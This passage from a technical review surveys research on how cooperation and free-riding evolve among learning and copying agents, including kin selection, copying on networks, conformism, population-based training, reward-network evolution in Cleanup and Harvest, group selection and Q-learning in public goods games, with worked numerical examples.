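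Recognising individuals can help defectors. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) let 32 independent learners choose their partners for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When learners saw an opponent's identity but only its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions, because defectors could find agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When learners saw five or ten past moves, knowing the opponent's identity no longer made a significant difference.

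A designer can instead write relatedness into the reward. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each of 64 independent learners a genotype of six genes. Each learner's reward was its own payoff plus h times its opponent's payoff, where h was the share of genes the two had in common. In a prisoner's dilemma, the learners learned to cooperate with opponents when h exceeded c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the added term, they all defected. But the agreement with Hamilton's rule follows almost directly from the reward, since cooperating changes it by hb − c. No agent copied another, so the experiment is not evidence that cloning would produce the same behaviour.

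### Parents that evolve to feed their offspring

*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether cloning can sustain costly help when nobody rewards it. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a 100-by-100 grid and gained energy by eating plants. An agent with at least 85 units of energy could spend 30 to produce an offspring next to itself, with a copy of its network weights plus small random changes. Agents did not learn during their lives, so behaviour changed only through survival and reproduction. An agent could also feed an adjacent agent by giving it one plant's worth of its own energy. Feeding an offspring did nothing for the parent's own survival or further reproduction.

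The researchers made infancy harder by reducing the energy infants got from food, or by making their attempts to eat or their attempts to move fail more often. They ran 20 simulations of 500,000 steps at each setting. In simulations where being fed lengthened infants' lives more, agents fed one another more and favoured their own offspring more. The researchers measured this favouritism as the share of feedings that went to offspring minus the share of encounters in which an agent was facing its offspring, so that feeding offspring more just because they stayed close did not count.

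The benefit of being fed accounted for about 25% of the variation in the logarithm of feeding and about 12% of the variation in favouritism. Both figures depend on comparing the lifespans of fed and unfed infants, which may overstate the benefit because infants that live longer have more chances to be fed. The link between the amount of feeding and favouritism was much stronger, at 71%, and does not depend on that comparison.

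Two more sets of simulations tested the effects of recognition and proximity separately. In one, agents could no longer see which infants were their own, and in the other, newborns appeared at random places on the grid. Both changes weakened the relationship between benefit and feeding, but random placement weakened it considerably more, so in this system a clone's birthplace mattered more than whether its parent could recognise it.

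Feeding one's own offspring is close to the best case for Hamilton's rule, because parent and infant have nearly identical networks. Contributions to a shared pool also go to unrelated agents, so the result does not show that cloning would sustain them. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes an earlier simulation that is closer to the shared-pool case. Offspring again started beside their parents, and some agents evolved to leave food uneaten so that it would spread. Their offspring inherited the places where this food grew, but the paper leaves open whether kin selection explains the restraint.

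Assortment is not always necessary. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) studied 16,384 short machine-code programs that reproduce by overwriting a partner's code. Each instruction uses energy, and one instruction steals energy from the partner but destroys a fifth of it. Starting from random bytes, the programs evolved to copy themselves, and stealing stayed at low levels even when partners met at random. Programs that stole too much drained the energy they needed to finish copying themselves. But structure mattered when the researchers distributed energy unevenly. Programs that met only their neighbours then kept their energy and complexity, while well-mixed populations collapsed into simpler programs with less energy.

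Cooperation in that system means only that a program does not steal, since even cooperators overwrite one another. Copying and stealing also draw on the same energy, and the result depends on this. In the five-player game, copying uses no resources, so a free-rider that ruins its group can still spread.

### Copying between neighbours on a network

On a network, agents play with their neighbours and copy them, so copies of a policy form clusters without anyone assigning groups. In 2006 Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, derived a condition for a game in which a cooperator pays c for each neighbour to receive b. Success-based copying favours cooperation if

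b/c > k,

where k is the number of neighbours. "Favours" means that a single cooperator at a random position is more likely to take over the population than it would be under neutral copying, where its chance is 1/N among N agents.

In the main model, a random agent dies at each step and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for it. The cooperator has lost ck by helping its k neighbours. But copying has already produced clusters, so the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has, and it receives b more. Its payoff minus the defector's is therefore b − ck.

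The derivation assumes a fixed network, a population much larger than k, the same number of neighbours for every agent, and weak selection, where the game has only a small effect on fitness. In simulations, the rule also worked well as an approximation for networks with unequal numbers of neighbours, although passing the threshold was not always enough to favour cooperation in populations of 100 or 500. With b = 5 and c = 1, the rule predicts that copying favours cooperation on a ring with two neighbours or a grid with four, but not on a grid with eight.

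A small change in the copying rule can reverse the prediction. If the chosen agent does not die but either keeps its policy or imitates a neighbour in proportion to fitness, b/c has to exceed k + 2, and a ratio of 5 no longer suffices on the four-neighbour grid. If the system instead first picks a successful agent from the whole population and then lets its offspring replace a random neighbour, copying never favours cooperation. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares four such rules under weak selection:

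| First step, across the population | Second step, among neighbours | Can copying favour cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an agent at random | Copy a neighbour, preferring high fitness | Yes |
| Copy an agent at random | Replace a neighbour, preferring low fitness | Yes |
| Copy an agent, preferring high fitness | Replace a neighbour at random | No |
| Remove an agent, preferring low fitness | Copy a neighbour at random | No |

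Cooperation can succeed only when fitness counts in the second, local step. Under the third rule, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster competes directly with the defector next to it, and its help goes to that rival. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, describe this as competition among relatives cancelling the advantage of helping them. They also mixed the first and third rules and found that only the pure third rule prevents cooperation completely. Real systems rarely follow one strict order of births and deaths, so a result that depends on the pure third rule may not apply to them.

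The number of neighbours is also a crude summary of a network. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) derives the exact threshold for any network, assuming weak selection and the first rule in the table. A cooperator has to earn more, on average, than a random agent two steps away, because those two agents compete for the same vacancies. On a star, where every other agent connects only to a central hub, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. If a link joins the hubs of two large stars, a benefit-to-cost ratio above 2.5 is enough.

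Strong ties between pairs help most. If each agent has five equally strong ties in a large network, b/c must exceed 5 for cooperation to be favoured. If one of the five is ten times as strong as the others, so that the pair play together and copy each other ten times as often, the threshold falls to about 1.9. A designer can therefore keep a network densely connected and still favour cooperation by giving each agent one main partner.

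*Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) likewise gives the threshold as a ratio of two network properties. Both depend on how long agents at various distances cooperate at the same time under neutral copying. This helps designers, because they can calculate the assortment a network creates before success has any influence on copying.

Sparse networks may also help agents that never copy. Son and colleagues also placed their independent learners on 300 random networks, with b/c set to 5. Mutual defection was more common on networks with more connections and shorter paths between agents. In one family of networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once more than about a fifth of all possible links existed. High cooperation on a sparse network is therefore not evidence that copying caused it.

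### Learning from parents and from peers

Agents can inherit a policy at birth and still copy others later. Cohen and colleagues modelled both processes in a large population, where each generation goes through three steps:

1. Agents meet in random pairs. A cooperator pays c and its partner gains b.
2. Each agent encounters a peer it might copy. With probability α this is the partner it has just played with, and otherwise it is a random agent. If the peer behaves differently, the agent adopts cooperation with probability T_A or defection with probability T_B.
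3. Agents reproduce in proportion to fitness, which is 1 plus their payoff. An offspring takes its parent's behaviour with probability v, and otherwise that of a random adult.

If both behaviours pass between peers equally well, so that T_A = T_B = T, cooperation spreads from any starting share when

c < b · αT/(1 − T).

The threshold is the same for every v above zero. At v = 0, payoffs have no effect because offspring do not inherit their parents' behavior.

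An example with b = 1.3, c = 0.1, α = 1/8, T = 0.5 and v = 1 shows where the condition comes from. Suppose 1,000 cooperators live among a vast number of defectors, so almost all of them are paired with defectors. After the copying step, 500 of them still cooperate, and because of the cost they leave 450 offspring. About 62.5 defectors have copied the cooperator they played with, and because they received help, they leave about 144 offspring. Another 437.5 defectors have copied a cooperator they did not play with, and they leave 437.5 offspring. The next generation has about 1,031 cooperators. If agents copied only random peers (α = 0), none of the converts would have received help, and the number would fall to 950.

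Cooperation spreads here because the agents that receive help may become helpers themselves before they reproduce. The original cooperators also escape some of the disadvantage, since half of them have switched to defection by the time the cost reduces their reproduction. With b still at 1.3, the highest cost at which cooperation spreads depends on α and T:

| α | T | αT/(1 − T) | Cost must be below |
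|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

Limiting contact to neighbours can link whom an agent plays with to whom it copies. If each agent on a grid picks one of its eight neighbours to play with and separately picks one to copy, it picks the same neighbour both times with probability 1/8. Cohen and colleagues simulated such a grid, 100 by 100, and the highest cost at which cooperation could persist agreed with the formula.

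In this model, payoffs affect only who reproduces, not whom agents copy, and peer copying is neutral when T_A = T_B. The result therefore does not support letting agents copy successful peers. A defector always earns more than the cooperator it plays with, so a preference for copying higher-earning partners would make T_B larger than T_A. With α = 1/8, b = 1.3 and v = 1, rare cooperators can spread at costs up to 0.11 if T_A and T_B are both 0.4, but they decline at any cost if T_B rises to 0.5. Only a much stronger link between playing and copying offsets this rise. If agents always copy their partners (α = 1), rare cooperators can again spread, at costs up to 0.84.

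The link may not last if agents can change it. Cohen and colleagues added a gene that sets α and found that variants that lower α spread as long as cooperators and defectors coexist. The share of cooperators falls with α until none are left. A cooperator that copies its partner risks becoming a defector after giving up payoff to cooperate, while a defector that copies its partner risks becoming a cooperator and losing its advantage. A designer who relies on this kind of assortment would do better to set whom agents copy than to let selection decide.

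### Copying the majority

Conformist copying, in which agents adopt whatever is most common around them, also ignores payoffs. In a group of five, a lone free-rider switches to contributing, but a lone contributor switches to free-riding. Conformism can therefore protect cooperation where it is already common and suppress it where it is rare.

*Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* examines which effect is stronger when cooperation has to spread from a single agent. Its model has 1,000 agents in separate groups. They mostly learn within their groups, by copying either higher earners or the majority, and occasionally compare payoffs with someone in another group. Cooperation became more likely to take over as conformism replaced success-based copying, but replacing success-based copying with random copying worked better at every setting tested. The improvement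 came from reducing success-based copying within groups, where it favours defectors. Conformism itself hindered cooperation, because when a cooperative policy reached a group of defectors, agents who copied the majority copied defection.

This result may depend on how groups compete. The same paper cites a simulation in which conformism could promote cooperation when whole groups replaced other groups, but cooperation could not evolve when it had to spread from one agent to another.

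The effect of conformity on cooperation depends on how evenly a network's connections are distributed. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 agents with four neighbours on average. When deciding whether to copy a neighbour's behaviour, an agent weighed that neighbour's payoff advantage against how common the behaviour was nearby, and agents differed in the weight they gave each. Conformity increased cooperation on a regular ring, where every agent had four neighbours, and made almost no difference on a small-world network, which is a ring with a few long-distance links. It reduced cooperation on a scale-free network, where a few hubs have far more connections than everyone else. Hubs can spread cooperation on such networks because others copy them, but conformist hubs tend to follow their less connected neighbours.

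## Choosing whose success decides what is copied

In the five-player game, the same copying rule can spread either free-riding or contribution, depending on whose reward it uses. If groups form at random and agents compare their own payoffs, free-riders lead by 0.4. If the designer instead scores every agent by its group's average payoff, each contributor raises that average by 0.4, because contributing turns 1 unit into 3 and the five players share the gain of 2. Both types have the same number of contributing partners on average, so contributors now lead by 0.4 and copying spreads contribution, even though groups still form at random. Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) reported in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* that selection by group results can also increase cooperation among people.

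A designer can also combine the two scores, giving weight w to the group's average and 1 − w to the agent's own payoff. Contributors then score higher when w exceeds 0.5. Larger groups need a higher w. In groups of 20 with the multiplier still at 3, a contributor raises the group's average by 0.1 and lowers its own payoff by 0.85, so w has to exceed about 0.89.

The designer also has to decide how much of an agent to copy. An agent that receives a contributor's whole policy contributes at once, but it may unlearn this if free-riding earns it more. The designer can instead copy only the contributor's motives, the part that determines what it finds rewarding. The recipient then has to learn how to contribute, but its own learning pushes it in that direction.

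### Population-based training

Population-based training is a widely applicable form of success-based copying that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Its purpose was to tune hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves a network's weights. Many networks train in parallel, and each repeats five steps:

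1. **Step.** Update the weights by ordinary training under the current hyperparameters.
2. **Evaluate.** Measure performance. In the reinforcement learning experiments, this was the reward from the last ten episodes.
3. **Ready.** Go on to copying only after enough training since the last time, which in those experiments was 1 to 10 million steps.
4. **Exploit.** Compare the agent with the rest of the population. Under one rule, truncation selection, an agent in the bottom 20% takes over the weights and hyperparameters of a random agent from the top 20%.
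5. **Explore.** Change the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and resume training.

On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional tasks, the best of 40 agents trained with this method averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best of 40 agents trained separately under randomly chosen settings. Copying weights without hyperparameters gave a smaller gain. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to luck, since when one agent happens to find something useful while exploring, others soon copy it.

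In those tasks, an agent's score did not depend on what the rest of the population did, so spreading the best agent's policy could not make that policy less successful. In a social dilemma, a policy can become less successful as it spreads. Suppose 50 agents play the five-player game in random groups, 45 contribute and 5 free-ride, and each agent's score is its own payoff averaged over many games. The top ten are then the 5 free-riders and 5 contributors, while the bottom ten are all contributors. If the bottom ten copy the top ten at random, about 5 of them become free-riders. The 10 free-riders now fill the top ten, so the next four rounds of copying increase their number to 20, 30, 40 and 50. Truncation selection uses only the agents' ranks, so a lead of 0.04 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.4. If the score were the group's average payoff, 5 contributors among 45 free-riders could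 take over just as quickly.

### Evolving motives in Cleanup and Harvest

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested both choices with deep reinforcement learning. They trained a population of 50 agents, drawing five at a time to play one of two games. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and 500 episodes ran in parallel.

In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in a field. Waste builds up in a separate body of water and slows the growth of apples, until none grow at all. Cleaning earns nothing and requires an agent to leave the field, so each agent does best if others clean. Episodes start with no apples and too much waste for any to grow.

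In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group gets more if everyone holds back. In both games, agents can also punish free-riders by tagging them, which lowers the tagger's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

Every condition included population-based training, which copied policy weights according to each agent's own return, the total reward it earned in an episode. In some conditions, agents also had a reward network, a neural network with only two hidden units that added its output to the agent's reward from apples and tags during learning. Its inputs summarised how all five players were doing. The retrospective version used each player's recent rewards, with older rewards fading by 2.5% per step. The prospective version used each player's own estimate of its future reward. Other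 players' success could therefore raise or lower the reward an agent learned from.

Policies changed through learning and copying, but the reward networks changed only through selection and small random mutations. With individual reward networks, each agent had its own, and selection favoured networks whose agents earned more. With shared reward networks, all five players in an episode used one drawn from a separate population, and selection favoured networks whose groups earned more in total.

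Wang and colleagues also compared random matching with assortative matchmaking, which ranked agents by recent cooperativeness and grouped agents of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking used the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it used how far the agent's return fell below the average of all players.

| Reward network | Matching | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
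|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Near 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| Individual, retrospective | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual, retrospective | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared, retrospective | Random | Very high | Very high |
| Shared, prospective | Random | Better than no network, but generally lower and less stable than retrospective | Same pattern |

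The 400 in Harvest is what the group collects when everyone picks apples as fast as possible, so it is not a sign of partial cooperation.

Assortative matchmaking did not help agents that had no reward networks, although in theory enough assortment lets success-based copying spread cooperation. A likely reason is that agents kept learning from the apples they collected themselves between rounds of copying. Even in a group of cleaners, an agent collects more apples by staying in the field, so learning would weaken any tendency to clean. Matchmaking also can do little to group cleaners together if hardly anyone cleans. Wang and colleagues did not test these explanations, but they concluded that both the matchmaking and the social inputs to the reward networks were key.

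Shared reward networks worked without matchmaking because everyone in a group had the same network, so a network that made its users selfish had no generous group-mates to exploit. In the five-player game, suppose one network makes its users contribute and another makes them free-ride. If each player has its own network and selection uses that player's own payoff, the contributing network trails by 0.4. If selection uses the group's average payoff, the contributing network leads by 0.4. If all five players share a network, it leads by 2, because a group of contributors earns 2 each and a group of free-riders earns nothing.

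The 2019 experiment changed two things at once, because only the shared networks were selected on group returns. But when five players share a network, their average return is one fifth of the group's total, so either measure would rank the network about the same. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from sharing. Testing individual networks selected on group returns would have shown how much this selection achieves by itself.

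The agents also evolved different motives in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the network's two output weights evolved to nearly zero, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a simple motive in which agents found it rewarding when others were rewarded. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to discourage others from picking too much. A designer who wrote one social motive by hand for both games could easily have chosen the wrong one for Harvest. Hand-written motives can still work, however. An earlier design that gave agents an aversion to inequality did about as well as the shared networks.

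All agents with reward networks had accurate information about one another's rewards, information that real systems often lack. The published error bands show variation among agents in the population, not between training runs, so it is hard to tell how reliably a new run would reach the same result.

### How far this counts against cloning alone

The Cleanup condition without reward networks is the closest counterexample to the claim that copying successful agents is enough to overcome free-riding. Its agents had neural network policies, learned from their own rewards between copies, and depended on unpaid work for food. Successful agents were copied whether or not they had cooperated. Total reward stayed near zero, although cloning restored cooperation in the farming simulation by Hamon and colleagues, which shared all these features.

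The difference may lie in how the populations change. Wang and colleagues kept theirs at 50, so each copy overwrote another agent, and agents had to earn more than others to spread. In the farming simulation, an agent reproduces when its cumulative reward passes a fixed upper threshold and dies when that reward falls below a lower one, and the population can grow to 32. A farmer can therefore reproduce even if a free-rider is earning more, and its clone adds a worker without removing anyone. The clone also joins its parent in the same environment, whereas agents in Cleanup met in random groups of five. The 2019 result shows that copying by individual success is not always enough to overcome free-riding, but it does not show that cloning fails in a population that grows and shrinks.

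Later work has also changed what the near-zero result implies about independent learning. In 2019, Wang and colleagues described self-interested learners as typically ending up with defection. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which such learners sustain cooperation without copying one another, provided they value the future enough relative to short-term temptation. The agents in Cleanup had a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away kept 37% of its value. In the farming simulation, agriculture required far-sighted agents, and the successful setting was 0.999, which preserves 90% of the same reward's value. Repeating the Cleanup experiment with more patient agents would show whether short-sightedness contributed to the failure.

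### Rewards for helping relatives

A designer can write social motives into the reward instead of evolving them, as Rosseau and colleagues did by weighting rewards according to shared genes. In their second experiment, learners could not tell opponents apart and had to treat them all alike. The 64 agents formed eight communities, each with its own three-gene genotype, and had nine connections on average. Cooperation increased when fewer connections crossed between communities and when the benefit b was larger relative to the cost c. Both effects follow from the reward, because a learner with one action for everyone should cooperate if its neighbours' average relatedness exceeds c/b. If connections form regardless of community, that average is about 0.49, so b/c has to exceed about 2. If two agents are ten times as likely to be connected when they share a community, the average rises to 0.75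 and b/c only has to exceed about 1.3.

This kind of reward would combine naturally with cloning, because a clone shares all its parent's genes. Five clones in one group would each learn from the sum of all their payoffs, and contributing would raise that sum by 2. But Rosseau and colleagues leave evolving populations to future work. They propose, for example, rewarding an agent for every step in which its own or related genotypes are still alive, and expect agents to favour closer relatives as food becomes scarce.

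Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let motives evolve in a population with births and deaths. Newborn prey and predators started with random policy networks and inherited from their parents only four numbers, which set how rewarding it was to eat, move, see prey and see predators. There was no selection between groups. In most of the five runs under the standard conditions, prey evolved to find the sight of other prey rewarding, which encouraged them to group together. In one run, two lineages with different motives coexisted for a long time. One relied on staying in groups, while the other kept apart and turned away from predators more strongly. The solitary lineage eventually became the more numerous.

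The study shows that motives can spread by inheritance even when every newborn must learn its behaviour from scratch. It provides weaker evidence about free-riding, because a prey animal that joins a group may be protecting itself. Food shortages made the evolved social rewards more negative, so individual selection on motives can lead agents to avoid each other as well as to group together.

### Malthusian reinforcement learning

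In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019) linked population size to reward in a different way. The name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. Agents belong to species, and all members of a species share one policy network. They play on many separate copies of a game, called islands. A species sends each of its members to island i with probability

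μᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ),

where the weights w change after every episode. The update raises the weight of islands where the species' members earned more than its average, although a further term keeps some members on less successful islands. High returns on an island therefore bring more members of that species there in later episodes.

Crowding can push agents to explore. In a game called Clamity, young clams can settle immediately and get a modest reward, or swim to distant food patches and get a larger one. Agents trained alone learned to settle at once, and adding a reward for curiosity did not reliably change this. On crowded islands, settling near others was costly, so agents spread out and discovered the patches. They continued to use the patches when tested alone. Agents trained in a fixed population of 32 also discovered the patches, but apparently less consistently.

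A second game, Allelopathy, tested specialisation. Each of two types of shrub suppresses the other's growth, so an agent that eats one type helps those that eat the other. Agents earn more by repeatedly eating the same type. Four species with separate networks achieved higher returns than a single species, both per agent and in total. In one version, specialists in the rarer shrub could earn up to 250 per shrub and specialists in the common one only 8. Leibo and colleagues call this version a social dilemma, because one role earns much more than the other but agents in each role do better when the other role is filled.

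Neither game tests free-riding as Cleanup does. Specialists in Allelopathy help others by eating the food that pays them best, so no one has to work for the group without reward. The population rule also prevents a cooperative species from replacing a selfish one. Each species has a fixed total number of members, so it can grow on one island only by shrinking elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues compare this to migration.

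Migration may not be enough, as the five-player game shows. Suppose contributors make up 80% of one island and 20% of another. Free-riders earn 1.92 on the first and 0.48 on the second, while contributors earn 1.52 and 0.08. Both types earn 1.44 more on the first island, so they have the same incentive to move there, and free-riders follow the contributors.

### What group-level selection costs

A group's total return gives only indirect information about each member, so selecting agents on group returns requires repeated games. Suppose half of a large population contributes and agents play in random groups of n. A contributor and a free-rider must each play about 2(n − 1) games for the contributor's average group score to exceed the free-rider's by two standard errors, which is 8 games in groups of five and 38 in groups of 20. Selecting whole groups also leaves fewer candidates, since 50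 agents form only ten groups of five.

Learning adds to the delay, because agents need time to learn from a motive before it can be judged. Wang and colleagues waited 4 million agent steps before allowing selection, and then scored networks by a running average in which each new episode counted for 0.1%. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolving reward functions as very computationally demanding, because every step of evolution includes a full learning process.

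*Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2026) is a more recent example of how much computation group selection can require. Its simulated agents reproduce after keeping their resources above a threshold for long enough, while selection between groups tunes the parts of the controller that all members share. Training used 50 groups, two starting conditions and 2,000 generations, with 4,000 time steps per simulation, or 800 million steps in total. The resulting groups kept using two food sources instead of all competing for one. But the study compared them with random controllers, not with controllers selected by individual success, so it does not show that group selection was necessary.

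Group selection also copies any free-riders that belong to a successful group. If three groups of five have five, four and zero contributors, their totals are 10, 8 and 0. Copying members in proportion to these totals raises the contributors' share from 60% to about 91%, but the free-rider in the second group is copied as often as each of its group-mates. If every group has four contributors and one free-rider, all groups earn the same, so selection between them cannot favour contributors. Reshuffling the members at random would help, because about a third of the new groups would have no free-rider.

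Protecting weaker members can be useful when members don't exploit each other. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025) divided 100 agents into groups of four and repeatedly replaced the least fit group with descendants of the fittest. Scoring a group by its best member produced fitter agents than scoring it by the sum of its members. The paper attributes this to weaker members surviving alongside strong ones, which kept the population diverse. In a public goods game, scoring groups by their best member would also protect free-riders.

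The best combination of team composition and level of selection depends on the task. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) compared individual and team selection for teams of identical and of different agents in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, and found that the best combination depended on how much cooperation a simulated foraging task required. A designer can also use different rewards for selection and learning. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that selects teams by their shared reward while each agent trains on its own local reward.

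When groups affect one another, the designer must also choose whether to compare each group with all others or with its neighbours. According to *The cancellation effect at the group level*, existing models of group selection had every group compete equally with every other. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, instead placed groups of about 100 on a ring, where each group could help the groups beside it at some loss to itself. Free-riding had the advantage both within groups and between them. Cooperation could still survive if groups competed with their neighbours for space, and selecting the best or worst group from the whole ring was not essential. Selection within groups also had to be weak enough relative to selection between them, or cooperation disappeared from a group before the group could split and spread.

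## Combining copying with individual learning

Reinforcement learners usually continue training after they copy a policy, so the copy is only a starting point. Further training keeps or improves the copied behaviour if the recipient's own rewards support it. Otherwise the behaviour fades, even if the agent it came from was very successful.

### What later training keeps and what it undoes

A contributor's policy combines a skill, such as finding and watering a field, with a tendency to use it. Copying saves the most time when the skill is hard to discover. Suppose each of 20 agents has a 1% chance per round of discovering how to water a field. On average, the first agent discovers it after about 5.5 rounds. The last takes about 360 rounds if everyone learns separately, but hardly longer than the first if agents can copy.

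The tendency to water is less likely to survive further training. In the five-player game with a multiplier of 3, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.4 whatever the others do, so a copier that trains on its own payoff gradually stops contributing. Suppose the policy contributes with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training adjusts θ. The gradient of the agent's expected payoff is then −0.4p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that starts out contributing 90% of the time takes about 330 updates to fall to 50%. An agent that starts at 99% takes about 2,700, and after 300 updates it still contributes almost 99% of the time. In a short test, a slow decline can therefore look like stable cooperation.

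Repeated copying can offset the drift if it favours contributors. Suppose copying compares agents by their groups' average payoffs, which gives contributors a lead of 0.4, while learning turns a fraction u of contributors into free-riders per time unit. Their share x then changes by

dx/dt = 0.4x(1 − x) − ux,

and settles at 1 − u/0.4. That is 75% if u is 0.1 and 25% if u is 0.3. At 0.4 or above, contributors disappear. If copying instead compares individual payoffs in a well-mixed population, it adds to the drift.

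Agents in the farming simulation by Hamon and colleagues also learn between copies. Without cloning, agriculture failed to appear in populations of more than about five, and the domesticated plant's abundance eventually levelled off, whereas with cloning its abundance kept growing. Copying apparently outpaced any drift away from farming in those runs, but counting how many clones of farmers later stopped farming would test this more directly.

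Further training can also lead an agent to drop a copied strategy that works poorly for it. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that when players differ, a player that adopts a higher earner's strategy may not improve its own payoff, because the strategy may not suit its circumstances.

### Sharing what works for everyone

Drift matters little when a copied behaviour benefits each agent that uses it. In Ellowitz's simulation, up to 50 disc-shaped robots in a square arena each learned to travel as far as possible. They used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards for each action in each situation. After a turn or a collision, a robot sent its policy with a set probability to every robot touching it, and each recipient adopted the policy if it was better than its own.

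Ellowitz's robots settled fastest when they shared at almost every opportunity, although Ellowitz had expected too much sharing to cut exploration short and slow learning down. Any amount of sharing also raised their final speed, especially in crowded arenas. Robots that learned separately developed different habits, such as turning left or right after a collision, and got in each other's way. Sharing gave them all the same habit. But each robot distinguished only 16 situations and had four actions, so there was little to discover. A harder task might have shown the loss of exploration that Ellowitz expected.

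Agents that can only watch others have to learn how to benefit from watching. Ordinary reinforcement learners rarely do, because they learn nothing from a demonstration that brings them no reward. Ndousse and colleagues show that Q-learning has a similar problem. While the agent receives no reward, all its value estimates fall towards zero, and it can predict zero without representing anything the expert did.

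Besides adding a prediction task, they built an environment, Goal Cycle, in which agents must visit identical-looking tiles in a hidden order and lose reward for mistakes, so an agent loses less by following an expert than by trial and error. Visible cues showed which agents were doing well. Novices trained partly with experts and partly alone, so that they wouldn't depend on an expert being present. These novices performed better alone than agents that had always trained alone, and they could follow unfamiliar experts in new environments, where agents trained by pure imitation did poorly. A similar prediction task did not help in the later open-world environment, so the task is not enough in general.

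The successful novices followed experts only when doing so increased their reward. This selectivity is useful in Goal Cycle, where one agent's reward does not depend on another's sacrifice. In a social dilemma, it would probably lead a novice to follow a contributor to the field but leave the watering to others.

### Copying and Q-learning on a lattice

Some direct comparisons favour individual learning over copying. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, each playing with its four nearest neighbours. With Q-learning, contribution survived once the multiplier exceeded about 3.29. With the Fermi rule for copying neighbours, it survived only above about 4.59, or 4.80 when all agents updated at once. In groups of five, a contributor loses 0.34 per unit contributed at a multiplier of 3.29 but only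 0.08 at 4.59, so contribution survived among Q-learners despite a much stronger incentive to free-ride. Contribution only begins to survive at these thresholds and may still be uncommon just above them. At a multiplier of 4.60, only about 13% of the copying agents contributed.

The two kinds of agent differed in more than whether they copied:

| | Fermi copying | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A single action, taken from a neighbour | The value of each action in three situations |
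| Information used | The neighbour's payoff and its own | Its own reward, and whether most neighbours contribute |
| Weight on later rewards | None | 0.9 per round |
| Where contributors survive | In clusters | Scattered across the grid |

Q-learners could contribute in some situations and withhold in others, and they valued later rewards. Zheng and colleagues found that agents contributed mainly when most of their neighbours were free-riding. Withholding usually looked better in that situation, but contributing sometimes looked better because it could lead out of a neighbourhood where nobody contributed. Contribution collapsed if agents gave too little weight to future rewards or too much to their latest one. The Fermi agents had no such conditional policies to copy. A comparison in which agents could copy whole Q-tables would show the effect of copying more clearly.

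Allowing agents to sit out for a fixed payoff of 1 lowered the Q-learners' threshold further, to about 2.02. The option to sit out may therefore matter almost as much to a designer as the choice between the two learning rules.

Cooperation may depend heavily on what Q-learners observe. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) used a lattice prisoner's dilemma in which each agent could condition its choice only on its own last action. Cooperation stayed low when agents learned from game payoffs alone and rose when part of the reward depended on an agent's record of cooperating. The game was different, so this is only indirect evidence about the public goods result.

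*MAPPO-LCR* (2025) found a different ranking when it compared learning rules in a spatial public goods game at a multiplier of 4.4. Fermi copying kept contribution at about 76%, Q-learning settled on a mixture of contributors and free-riders, and MAPPO, a policy-gradient method with a shared value estimate, collapsed into free-riding. MAPPO came close to full contribution only with an added reward for local cooperation. In the 2024 study, copying sustained no contribution at 4.4, so the same copying rule gives different results in different set-ups. Neither study supports a general claim that one type of learner cooperates more.

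### Learners that change at different speeds

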